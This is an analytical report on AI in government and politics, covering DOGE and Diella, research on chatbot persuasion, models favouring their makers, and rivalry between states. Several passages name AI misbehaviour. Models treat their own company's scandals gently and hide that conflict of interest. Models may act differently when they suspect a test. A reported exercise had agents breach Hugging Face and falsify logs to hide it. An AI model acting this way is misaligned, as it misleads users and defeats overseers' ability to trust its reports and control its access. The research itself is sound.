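HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a guide for those reviewers, describes a spreadsheet with a row for each section of a regulation. Reviewers typed changes into yellow cells, and the system turned them into draft legal notices. The guide says that the tool's focus is "on deletions" and that reviewers should make additions and major revisions in separate documents. A neutral review might find some rules too weak, but this design made that conclusion harder to record than a deletion.

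TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which relays a Washington Post story from July 2025, reports that DOGE planned to use its AI tool to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. The tool had already processed 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks. One lawyer reviewing these full-time would have had less than five minutes for each, and a team of ten about 45 minutes. The quality of the review depended heavily on how many lawyers took part and how closely they read.

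According to TechSpot, the tool also misread the law. That is a serious fault in software meant to find rules that the law no longer requires. By the anniversary in January 2026, far fewer than half of federal regulations were gone. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed repeal and consider objections to it, which takes a long time.

DOGE's best-known demand was for federal employees to email a weekly list of about five things they had done. NBC News reported in February 2025 that AI would assess the replies to help decide whose jobs were necessary. Musk denied this and said the email was only a check on whether employees had a pulse. The government ended the exercise that August, and it remains unclear whether AI assessed any replies.

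It is also unclear which of DOGE's tools were still in use in 2026. In November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body. The HUD documents became public in 2026 but describe work from the previous summer.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Diella was created by an incumbent government rather than an anti-elite movement. Edi Rama had been prime minister of Albania for 12 years and had just won a fourth term when he presented it in September 2025. But he used an anti-bureaucratic argument against his own administration. Diella was to take over procurement, the state's purchases of goods and services, where corruption has been a persistent problem. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures showing that prosecutors had brought corruption-related cases against 30 former senior officials, with ten convictions.

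Rama promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes him as saying that Diella never sleeps, needs no pay and "has no personal interests". Lajmifundit's *Detaje/ Si qeveria Rama 4 do t'ia kalojë prokurimet publike, Inteligjencës Artificiale* reports that AI would handle 95 per cent of procurement and an official would only sign at the end. At a conference in Berlin, Rama called Diella his daughter and added, half joking, that it was "very loyal to her father" (Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026)). But a minister who polices tenders ought to be loyal to the rules, even when the prime minister would rather ignore them.

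Diella is not legally a minister. Presidential decrees from September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", and 39 MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike those provisions down. The court rejected their petition on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) explains that the court did not rule on the merits. The court held that the decrees applied to one person and set no general rules, and that the petitioners had no standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers.

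The court ruled for the government but denied that Diella was a minister, describing it as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It said that technology cannot create, transfer or replace a legal power, so the official who holds the power remains responsible for how the AI uses it. Authorities must also be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data (Radio Nacional, *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, 2026). Two judges dissented, arguing that only a human being can bear a minister's political and legal responsibility and that presenting software as a minister was more than a matter of image.

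Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that it was still a chatbot in February 2026, and an IT expert said there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In November 2026 the government used Diella's avatar to present its new centralised procurement model in a video message (24 Ore, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026).

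Rama's accounts of the procurement work are hard to reconcile. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, he said that people were no longer involved in a very high percentage of the workflow, although the responsible commission would still make the final decision. In another, he said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and that the government was now ready to start building the system (Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*).

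The plan Rama presented in November 2026 is more modest than his original promise. AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer had to collect paperwork for every bid (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). The Albanian Government says the information would come from more than 40 public registries. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

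Letting AI gather documents is the lowest degree of delegation, but it could still prevent some abuse, because an official could no longer lose or alter a bidder's papers. It would not stop an official from writing a specification that only one company could meet.

Nobody can yet measure how much corruption Diella has prevented, according to a New York Times story relayed by Alfapress. The story cites a December 2025 analysis by the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited the AI minister with more efficient and impartial procurement decisions. That is hard to accept because Diella was still a chatbot two months later. Rama points out that more companies now win contracts relative to the number of tenders. But he has also moved tenders out of the ministries and into a central purchasing body, which could explain the increase without any AI.

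Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that none of the accused had been indicted by August 2026, and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The allegations still matter because the people who run a system decide what data it gets. Brojka adds that an AI trained on tenders with hidden corruption could learn to favour the same bidders and make their success look legitimate.

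Rama presented Diella as a way to fight a corrupt elite, but the opposition has attacked it from the start. Its members of parliament banged their fists and shouted when Rama introduced Diella, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's group in parliament, called Diella a "virtual facade" that hid the government's enormous daily thefts, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*.

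### Do people who distrust politicians prefer AI?

Some surveys find surprisingly high support for AI in politics. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some national parliamentarians with an AI that had access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent supported the idea. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 59 per cent in Italy, but 69 per cent of British respondents opposed it.

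Italians and Spaniards tend to distrust their politicians, but the British do not trust theirs much either, so distrust may not explain the result. Comparing countries also cannot show whether the distrustful people within each country were the ones who wanted AI.

In two experiments and a follow-up study published in 2021, Nicolas Spatola and Karl MacDorman found that people were more willing to accept artificial decision-makers in politics and security when they considered their leaders or government untrustworthy, disappointing or immoral. This is the most direct support for the idea that distrust makes AI attractive.

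In a 2020 experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to judge European Union decisions made by politicians, by an algorithm or by both together. Participants tended to see decisions by the algorithm alone as illegitimate. They considered the process and results of joint decisions about as legitimate as those of the current system, in which politicians decide alone, but thought the current system gave citizens more of a say.

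*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of the sample approved of a model that gave AI 25 per cent of the weight in decisions and politicians 75 per cent. Approval of a model that gives AI a smaller role than politicians is little evidence that people want AI to replace officials.

General distrust could also make people wary of AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which surveyed 11 Americans a day, predicted that less trusting people would foresee harmful uses and therefore support AI less. In a British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, a favourable description of AI in public services raised trust in government but also made people feel they had less control.

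None of these studies was designed to measure populist attitudes. Someone who distrusts politicians may welcome any alternative to them, including a panel of judges, a referendum or a general. Researchers could test this better by offering the same people all of these options as well as AI, and checking whether those with strong populist attitudes chose AI more often than others did.

AI has done poorly when voters could choose it. In Tama, a city of about 150,000 people near Tokyo, a candidate who promised to let AI run the city won roughly 4,000 votes for mayor in 2018. In 2022 the "AI Mayor" received 516. In Britain's 2024 general election, a businessman who stood as "AI Steve" got 179 votes. These were fringe campaigns that would probably have lost anyway, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a major party adopted the idea.

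### Whose machine is it?

Many populists attack AI as a project of the elite. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, shares Musk's hostility to the permanent civil service but has attacked him and other technology billionaires as a new ruling class. In 2025 Bannon campaigned against a proposal to bar US states from regulating AI for up to ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. So Trump's coalition contained both people who wanted AI to replace officials and people who saw its makers as the enemy.

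Anti-elite movements that oppose AI have a natural audience. *What is Work For?* (2026) reviews research suggesting that workers who lose income to trade or automation can turn to anti-establishment populist parties. If the same is true of AI, a leader who uses it to replace government clerks may alarm some of the voters who dislike those clerks most. In the 2026 US elections, candidates gained more from attacking data centres than from defending them.

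Which version persuades people probably depends largely on who owns the system. A leader can present software that cancels contracts as the taxpayers' own tool, but this is harder when the richest man in the world runs it. Foreign suppliers and secretive agencies also make it harder. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* discusses giving each citizen control of a personal AI agent that might vote on their behalf. Populists would find that harder to attack as an elite project, though they could still ask who built the underlying model.

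Replacing officials with AI also means a leader can no longer blame them for failures. The leader may instead blame the software or its makers, as Boris Johnson did with a "mutant algorithm". That is easier for a leader who has kept a distance from the system than for Rama, who called Diella his daughter and whose country's highest court has said that officials remain responsible. In the VA case, the software did not shield the people who used it from blame, since Senator Richard Blumenthal criticized both "cruel and dumb AI formulas" and "DOGE bros".

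No study has tested these effects of ownership and blame directly, but they suggest that the appeal of AI may change with time. If a minister tells the 82-year-old woman that she has waited months for home care because the assessors are idle, she may welcome a machine. Once the machine has given her four hours a week and the assessors have gone, the minister can no longer blame them. If she learns how the system reached its result, she may blame the minister.

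## Could AI systems calm or redirect the anger against them?

The 82-year-old woman in the home-care example may well ask a chatbot why she gets only four hours a week. It might explain how the assessment tool works and help her ask for a review. It might also politely tell her that the tool is usually right and that an appeal would take months. If chatbots discouraged most people in her position, a backlash might never form, even without a ban on protests.

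AI could weaken a backlash by talking people out of their views, by choosing and summarising the news they see, by handling complaints so privately that victims never find one another, or by helping the authorities predict and prevent protests. A government might use any of these methods to protect a policy, or a company to protect a product. More speculatively, an AI system might use them to pursue aims of its own. The evidence on persuasion is by far the strongest, because researchers have run large experiments on it.

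### How far one conversation can shift an opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the position again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

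A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points relative to the control group, and xAI's Grok-3 moved them by 9.1. These are points on a scale of agreement, not percentages of people converted, so someone who goes from 30 to 42 has moved a long way but still disagrees. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the change.

Facts worked better than storytelling or appeals to people's moral values. Models told to provide information shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports American experiments in which tailored messages were also not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interaction had no clear benefit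 in those experiments either, whereas in Britain a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The two teams studied different countries and issues, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one of these methods, the model wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most convincing. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of a much larger commercial model. A party, a contractor or a campaign group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the resources of a large AI company.

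Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied conversations with chatbots about candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Over 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, these conversations shifted people's preference between the two candidates by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month.

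Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4. The shifts in Canada were larger, at 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. When the pro-Poilievre chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence, its effect fell to 2.5 points.

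Calming people is different from changing their preference, and the results on turnout are more direct evidence about calming. The American chatbots made their own candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote, but had no significant effect on the other candidate's supporters. The median participant already put the chance of voting at 100 per cent, which left little room for a rise but plenty for a fall. The chatbots therefore won over some opponents without making the rest less willing to vote.

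People may be easier to persuade on subjects they have thought about less. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. Few voters have a settled view of government algorithms, so a chatbot might persuade them more easily on that subject than on Trump.

### AI against people who persuade for a living

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The first three experiments measured opinions of British policies on a scale from 0 to 100.

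| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Many later spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

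The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. The truth of the claims hardly mattered, because people who had heard more false ones were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

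The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each participant give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments responded. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months. Robodebt ran for more than four years, so a government that wanted to talk its victims out of their anger would have had to keep talking to them. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or diminish.

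### From a paid conversation to an election

None of these numbers measures the effect on an electorate. The participants were paid to take part, and in the 2026 policy experiments a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people would stop reading after the first long paragraph. People would also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. Nature Asia (2025) points out that people in the experiments on candidates knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns. Vargiu and Nai cite an estimate that real-world political advertising shifts votes by less than one percentage point.

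A rough calculation shows how much depends on reach and durability:

extra votes per 100 voters = extra votes per 100 conversations × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts.

| | Cautious assumptions | Generous assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra votes per 100 conversations | 2 | 7 |
| Share of voters reached | 10% | 50% |
| Share of the effect left on polling day | 15% | 40% |
| Extra votes per 100 voters | 0.03 | 1.4 |

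The first row uses roughly the smaller American shift for Harris and the larger Canadian one for Poilievre. The lasting shares are close to those in the two sets of British experiments, although those experiments measured policy opinions, not votes. The figures for reach are guesses.

In Poland's presidential run-off of June 2025, Karol Nawrocki beat Rafał Trzaskowski by 50.9 per cent to 49.1. The result would have been a tie if 0.9 of every 100 voters had switched from Nawrocki to Trzaskowski. A pro-Trzaskowski chatbot could have reversed the result on the generous assumptions, provided the extra votes came from Nawrocki. On the cautious ones, it would have supplied about a thirtieth of the votes Trzaskowski needed. In Ohio's 2026 Senate race, about 2.5 voters in 100 would have had to switch, which is more than even the generous estimate.

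A campaign can also choose when to hold its conversations. If they all took place on the eve of the vote and their effect didn't fade, the generous estimate would rise to 3.5 votes in 100, enough to change the Ohio result. Keeping people calm about a welfare scandal for years is harder, because the effect has time to fade.

The calculation's most important assumption is how many voters the chatbot reaches. Few campaigns could persuade half the electorate to hold a long political conversation, but a company whose chatbot half the country already used might not have to persuade anyone to start one. The calculation also assumes that only one side has a chatbot. If a rival reached the same voters equally well, the two effects might cancel out.

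### Do chatbots defend AI and its makers?

A company with that kind of reach would not need to run a campaign if its chatbot already favoured it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested for this by asking 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance and used 25 versions of the request, such as asking whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

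Finke and Casper adjusted for how bad each story was and how gently each model treated scandals in general. The remaining difference shows how much more gently a company's models treated its own scandals. On a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The study found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

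Individual answers could be much more lopsided than these averages. In one that Finke and Casper picked out as especially favourable, the user shared a blog post describing how xAI's chatbot, Grok, had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. The user asked how to change their dealings with xAI as a result, and a newer version of Grok replied, "No changes needed."

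In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI models questions that were identical except for one detail. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias towards their maker, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Many of the biases were small, and the team developed its tests mainly on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

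OpenAI's models favoured the company when they discussed scandals but not when they estimated the chance of a crash. This bias probably depends on the question, so finding no bias on one question is limited reassurance about others.

It may also depend on which version of a model people use. *Relative Bias* (2025) compared several models' answers to ten sensitive questions about Meta. The company's own chatbot differed clearly from the rest, but the open version of Llama 4, the model it ran on, did not. Finke and Casper tested Meta's models directly rather than through its chatbot, which may be why they found nothing. Ten questions is a small sample, but a company can change a chatbot's behaviour after releasing the underlying model.

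Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour AI in general. They asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, what career to follow, what to invest in or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. This does not prove bias, since AI may be good advice, but their salary test is more convincing. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10 per cent, while in matched real jobs the AI roles paid less than 3 per cent more. All 11 models also overestimated AI salaries by more than they overestimated others.

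None of these studies covered AI in government. A model that overestimates AI salaries might also overrate a welfare algorithm, but that is a guess. Researchers could test it by showing chatbots the same refusal of home care, attributed to an official in half the cases and to software in the other half, and comparing how strongly the chatbots recommended an appeal.

Finke and Casper suggest three possible reasons for the favouritism they found. A company may have wanted its models to protect its reputation. It may have caused the favouritism by accident, for example by training its models on documents its employees had written. Or a model may have developed the aim itself, because its maker's reputation serves its own survival or influence. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. But if capable models tended to develop this aim on their own, one would expect Google's models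 to show favouritism too, and the newest models to show the most. Google's showed none, and in all four companies with significant favouritism the newest model showed the least. However, models may behave better when they recognise a test, and in at least 23 answers Claude models suggested that the user might be testing them.

### Choosing the news

A chatbot can affect opinion through which facts it includes, without arguing for anything. A summary of the home-care dispute might be true in every sentence, yet open with the department's aim of giving similar people similar funding and omit that assessors cannot change the result. Such an omission is harder to criticize publicly than one on a newspaper's front page, because each chatbot user gets a summary that nobody else sees.

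The company that runs an AI system is best placed to steer what it says, and a very small change can be enough. Finke and Casper cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, then head of engineering at xAI, about Grok's standing instructions. Someone had added an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and xAI removed the instruction after users found it. Anyone could see the instructions by asking Grok for them. If xAI had hidden them, outsiders would have had to compare a great many answers to notice the omission.

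Musk's companies run both the social network X and the chatbot Grok. He said in October 2025 that Grok would read every post on X to recommend content. He can therefore influence which complaints about an algorithm spread on X and how Grok describes them.

A government could steer the news through AI companies. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and a less open government elsewhere might attach conditions to contracts or licences. An AI system with aims of its own would have to favour the same side across millions of separate conversations to steer the news. The favouritism that Finke and Casper measured is consistent across conversations, but it concerns companies' reputations, and nothing suggests that the models were trying to protect their role in government.

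### Complaints that stay private

Suppose 1,000 people complain in the same month about the same fault in a benefits program. If they have to phone, the line jams, callers tell the local newspaper, and a clerk who keeps hearing the same story mentions it to her manager. A chatbot could answer all 1,000 within seconds, apologise, explain the rules, and send the 50 most persistent to an official who corrects their cases. The other 950 might give up, and none of them would learn that others had the same problem.

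The jammed telephone line is bad service, but it is also evidence. Without it, a campaign may never begin.

The department or its contractor would be directing the chatbot, but neither would need to intend to hide anything. A manager who judged the chatbot by how many complaints it closed would also end up keeping complainants apart. There is no well-documented case of a government using a chatbot this way, but Australian officials did something similar without one when they settled Robodebt appeals one at a time.

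Governments may well fear complainants talking to each other more than they fear the complaints themselves. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors, who were mostly human, left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. A chatbot that handled each grievance separately would leave fewer such posts to remove.

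The same records could also expose the fault. A program that sorted the 1,000 complaints by cause might find the error in an afternoon, long before a journalist did. Somebody would have to run it, and the results would have to reach people who wanted to act on them.

### Predicting a protest

Since November 2012, an American research project called EMBERS has issued forecasts of civil unrest in ten Latin American countries, using news reports, social media posts and economic data. It correctly forecast the rise and fall of protest in Brazil in June 2013. Kulveit and colleagues have much more capable systems in mind.

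Protests are rare in any one place, which makes them hard to predict without false alarms. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 towns, 10 will have a serious protest next week. A system that correctly flags 9 of those towns and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the others would give the police about 59 warnings, about 50 of them false. A government that sent officers to all the flagged towns might well provoke the anger it wanted to avoid. A dictatorship might accept that risk, and it could watch known organisers instead of whole towns.

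A government that forecasts protests over a welfare algorithm could ban the protests or fix the algorithm. Some Gulf rulers seem to have answered the threat of revolt with concessions. Better forecasts might lead an elected government to make concessions sooner, but a government with reliable security forces and no election to face would have more reason to use the forecasts to make arrests.

Police and ministries would control such a system, usually with a company's help. An AI could use it for its own purposes only if officials followed its warnings without checking them, which again raises the question of who really makes a delegated decision.

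### Why the anger has grown anyway

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and hostility to AI has grown as chatbots have spread. Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, and in November 2026 voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could. If chatbots were calming people about AI, the effect was too weak to prevent this. They may still have had some effect, since concern might have risen further without them. But the public did not become friendlier, even though AI companies had strong reasons to want that and could reach much of the public directly.

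So far, distrust of AI does not seem to protect people from its arguments. Labeling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper.

Competition offers more protection, at least against bias towards a single company. A user who suspects Grok of favouring xAI can ask Claude, which a rival company makes. When Finke and Casper asked a DeepSeek model about an accusation by OpenAI, its answer mentioned that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of other people's data. But rivals have less reason to correct a bias in favour of AI as a whole. Every model that Trabelsi and colleagues tested was biased in the same direction on salaries, and companies that hope to sell software to governments share an interest in making such software look good.

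Opponents can use AI too. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. AI could also help them connect the harm to the software, a step at which many campaigns fail. If 300 home-care applicants pooled their assessments and funding levels, a volunteer with an AI model could check whether people whose daughters visit on Sundays get fewer hours of care. In 2016 the lawyers in Arkansas had to put officials under oath to find out how their state's formula worked.

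Individual claimants have used simple versions of such tools for a decade. DoNotPay, which the student Joshua Browder launched in 2015, drafted appeals against parking fines. The following year he said it had overturned 160,000 fines in London and New York. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of never testing whether its "robot lawyer" matched a human one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Newer models write far better letters, but they sometimes invent legal cases, which could cause an otherwise sound claim to fail.

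Help with individual appeals can leave a bad system running. If a chatbot wins the woman her eight hours, she has no further reason to protest, even though her neighbour still has only four. But ten thousand well-written appeals in one month would be much harder to ignore than Robodebt's scattered ones, unless the ministry used AI to answer them. The company or charity behind the tool would also have a record of everyone who had received the same wrong decision, which no claimant had in the Robodebt years. It could use the record to start a class action, or just keep it as customer data.

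## Would competition between states prevent a reversal?

Ten thousand well-written appeals might convince a minister that the home-care algorithm is bad. The minister could still reply that other countries are automating too, and that a country that returned to slower human administration would fall behind.

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will create pressure on decision-makers everywhere to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who don't. They develop this argument mainly for companies. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while training an expert takes years, so a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

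A state that insisted on a reversal might lose a war to an enemy whose systems reacted faster, or lose investment to a neighbour with quicker regulators. An editorial carried by Mint warns that if Europe and Canada stifled AI while others pressed ahead, their losses could be unrecoverable, because few countries have caught up with the first to industrialise. LabourList's *‘The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast’*, an article for supporters of Britain's governing party, argues that resisting AI "just doesn't work for a country like the UK", which depends on American technology investment and would lose influence in Washington and San Francisco.

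The argument about companies applies less strongly to states. An inefficient company goes bankrupt, usually within a few years, but badly run states survive for decades, and conquest has been rare since 1945. A state that fell behind would more likely become poorer and less influential than disappear. That would still be a serious loss, and how serious would depend on what its rivals did.

### Two versions of the contest

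Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to automate some function of government or to restrain themselves and leave it to people. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to Country A and the second is its value to Country B. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | B restrains itself | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

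If state B does not automate, state A gets 4 by automating and 3 by not automating. If B automates, A gets 1 by automating and 0 by not automating. A therefore does better by automating in either case, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 1, although each would have had 3 if neither had automated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that automating alone is worth 2 instead of 4, because the system also endangers its owner. An automated missile-warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for an attack could start a war that its own side loses too.

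| | B restrains itself | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A automates** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better by automating if B automates, but it does better by holding back if B holds back. This is an assurance game, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to hold back. If p is the probability that B holds back, A's expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p, from automating. Holding back is therefore better for A when p is above one half.

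A popular revolt would have different effects in these two games. Suppose both countries have automated and A's voters force their government to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's payoff drops from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 4, so B has no reason to follow. In the assurance game, B's payoff rises only to 2, and B could get 3 by stopping too. If B believes that A's voters will punish any government that automates again, the revolt may reassure B more than a diplomat's promise could, though A would still take a risk by stopping first.

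### What verification changes

Suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a country that secretly automates early enough for the other to automate too. If they catch it, both countries get 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, secret automation against a country that restrains itself now yields 4 half the time and 1 half the time. The average is 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, while the deceived country gets 0.5 on average. A now does better by restraining itself if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, so inspection has turned the dilemma into an assurance game. In the original assurance game, inspection lowers how likely A must think B's restraint is, from 50 per cent to 25, for A to restrain itself.

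But if inspection has less than a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat, automating remains A's better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, however much A trusts B. Catching the cheat also doesn't help if A can no longer respond, or if a few months' head start decides the contest.

Automation is unusually hard to inspect. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a program can run in any data centre, and a visitor who sees an officer approving decisions can't easily tell whether the officer is thinking about them. A general could be in the same position as Australian home-care officials, who formally make decisions that they have no power to change.

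### Which functions does rivalry affect?

Rivalry directly affects cyber defence and some kinds of combat, because an opponent can exploit every second of delay. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserved certain decisions for humans. But much of a defence ministry's work does not depend on speed. For example, it could pay pensions by hand without weakening the army.

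Tax and economic regulation are partly exposed to competition between states. A company that waits two years for a permit in one country may build in another, and a tax office without good software may miss evasion. But companies dislike arbitrary decisions, and a tax office that cannot explain its demands might drive some away. Fear of falling behind can weaken rules even where nobody has measured the disadvantage, and it was one of the arguments for delaying the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI.

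School grades and benefit decisions are hardly exposed to competition between states. No foreign government gained anything when England replaced the grades its exam formula had produced in 2020. Suppose a country handles 500,000 applications for home care a year, and a human decision takes an hour longer than an automated one. If each official works 2,000 hours a year, the country needs 250 more officials to return these decisions to humans. It may have trouble finding them, but taking 250 people from the rest of the economy is too small a loss to decide which country leads the world.

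If a country did everything without AI, these small costs would add up, and each would be larger if AI were very capable. The economic argument would then apply to the state as a whole. But it would still be about how much voters are willing to pay for human judgement, which is a normal question for an election.

The history of abandoned algorithms slightly supports this division. Governments defended Robodebt by citing the savings it promised, and the home-care tool by citing the need for consistency. Joanna Redden's team recorded ten kinds of reason for 61 cancellations, and foreign competition was not among them, though a list of reasons for stopping some systems is unlikely to show what kept others running.

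### Do shared suppliers blur the distinction?

The same company may sell a model to an army and a welfare office, and the two may rent computers in the same building. A government that banned the company or closed the building because of a welfare scandal would also weaken its defence. A smaller country might hesitate to offend a supplier it needs for something else, or to offend that supplier's government.

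Competition between states matters more for the revolt that happened in 2026 than for one against automated decisions. American voters opposed data centres, which supply computing power to the whole industry. Before the November votes, Mint reported that protests had stopped projects worth nearly $100 billion. Someone who believes that computing power decides the contest with China has a coherent reason to worry about that. But a law requiring a person to decide home-care claims would not close any data centres or affect the army's contracts.

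A shared supplier can also spread harm from one government function to another. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A ministry might therefore want to keep an alternative to its supplier for security. That would make the old caseworkers and their routines a strategic asset, though people who make the competition argument usually count them only as a cost.

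### How politicians used the argument in 2026

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", with outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. By calling for coordination, they accepted part of the competition argument, that a company or country that slowed down alone might lose its lead. They might also benefit from a general agreement to slow down, because their companies were ahead.

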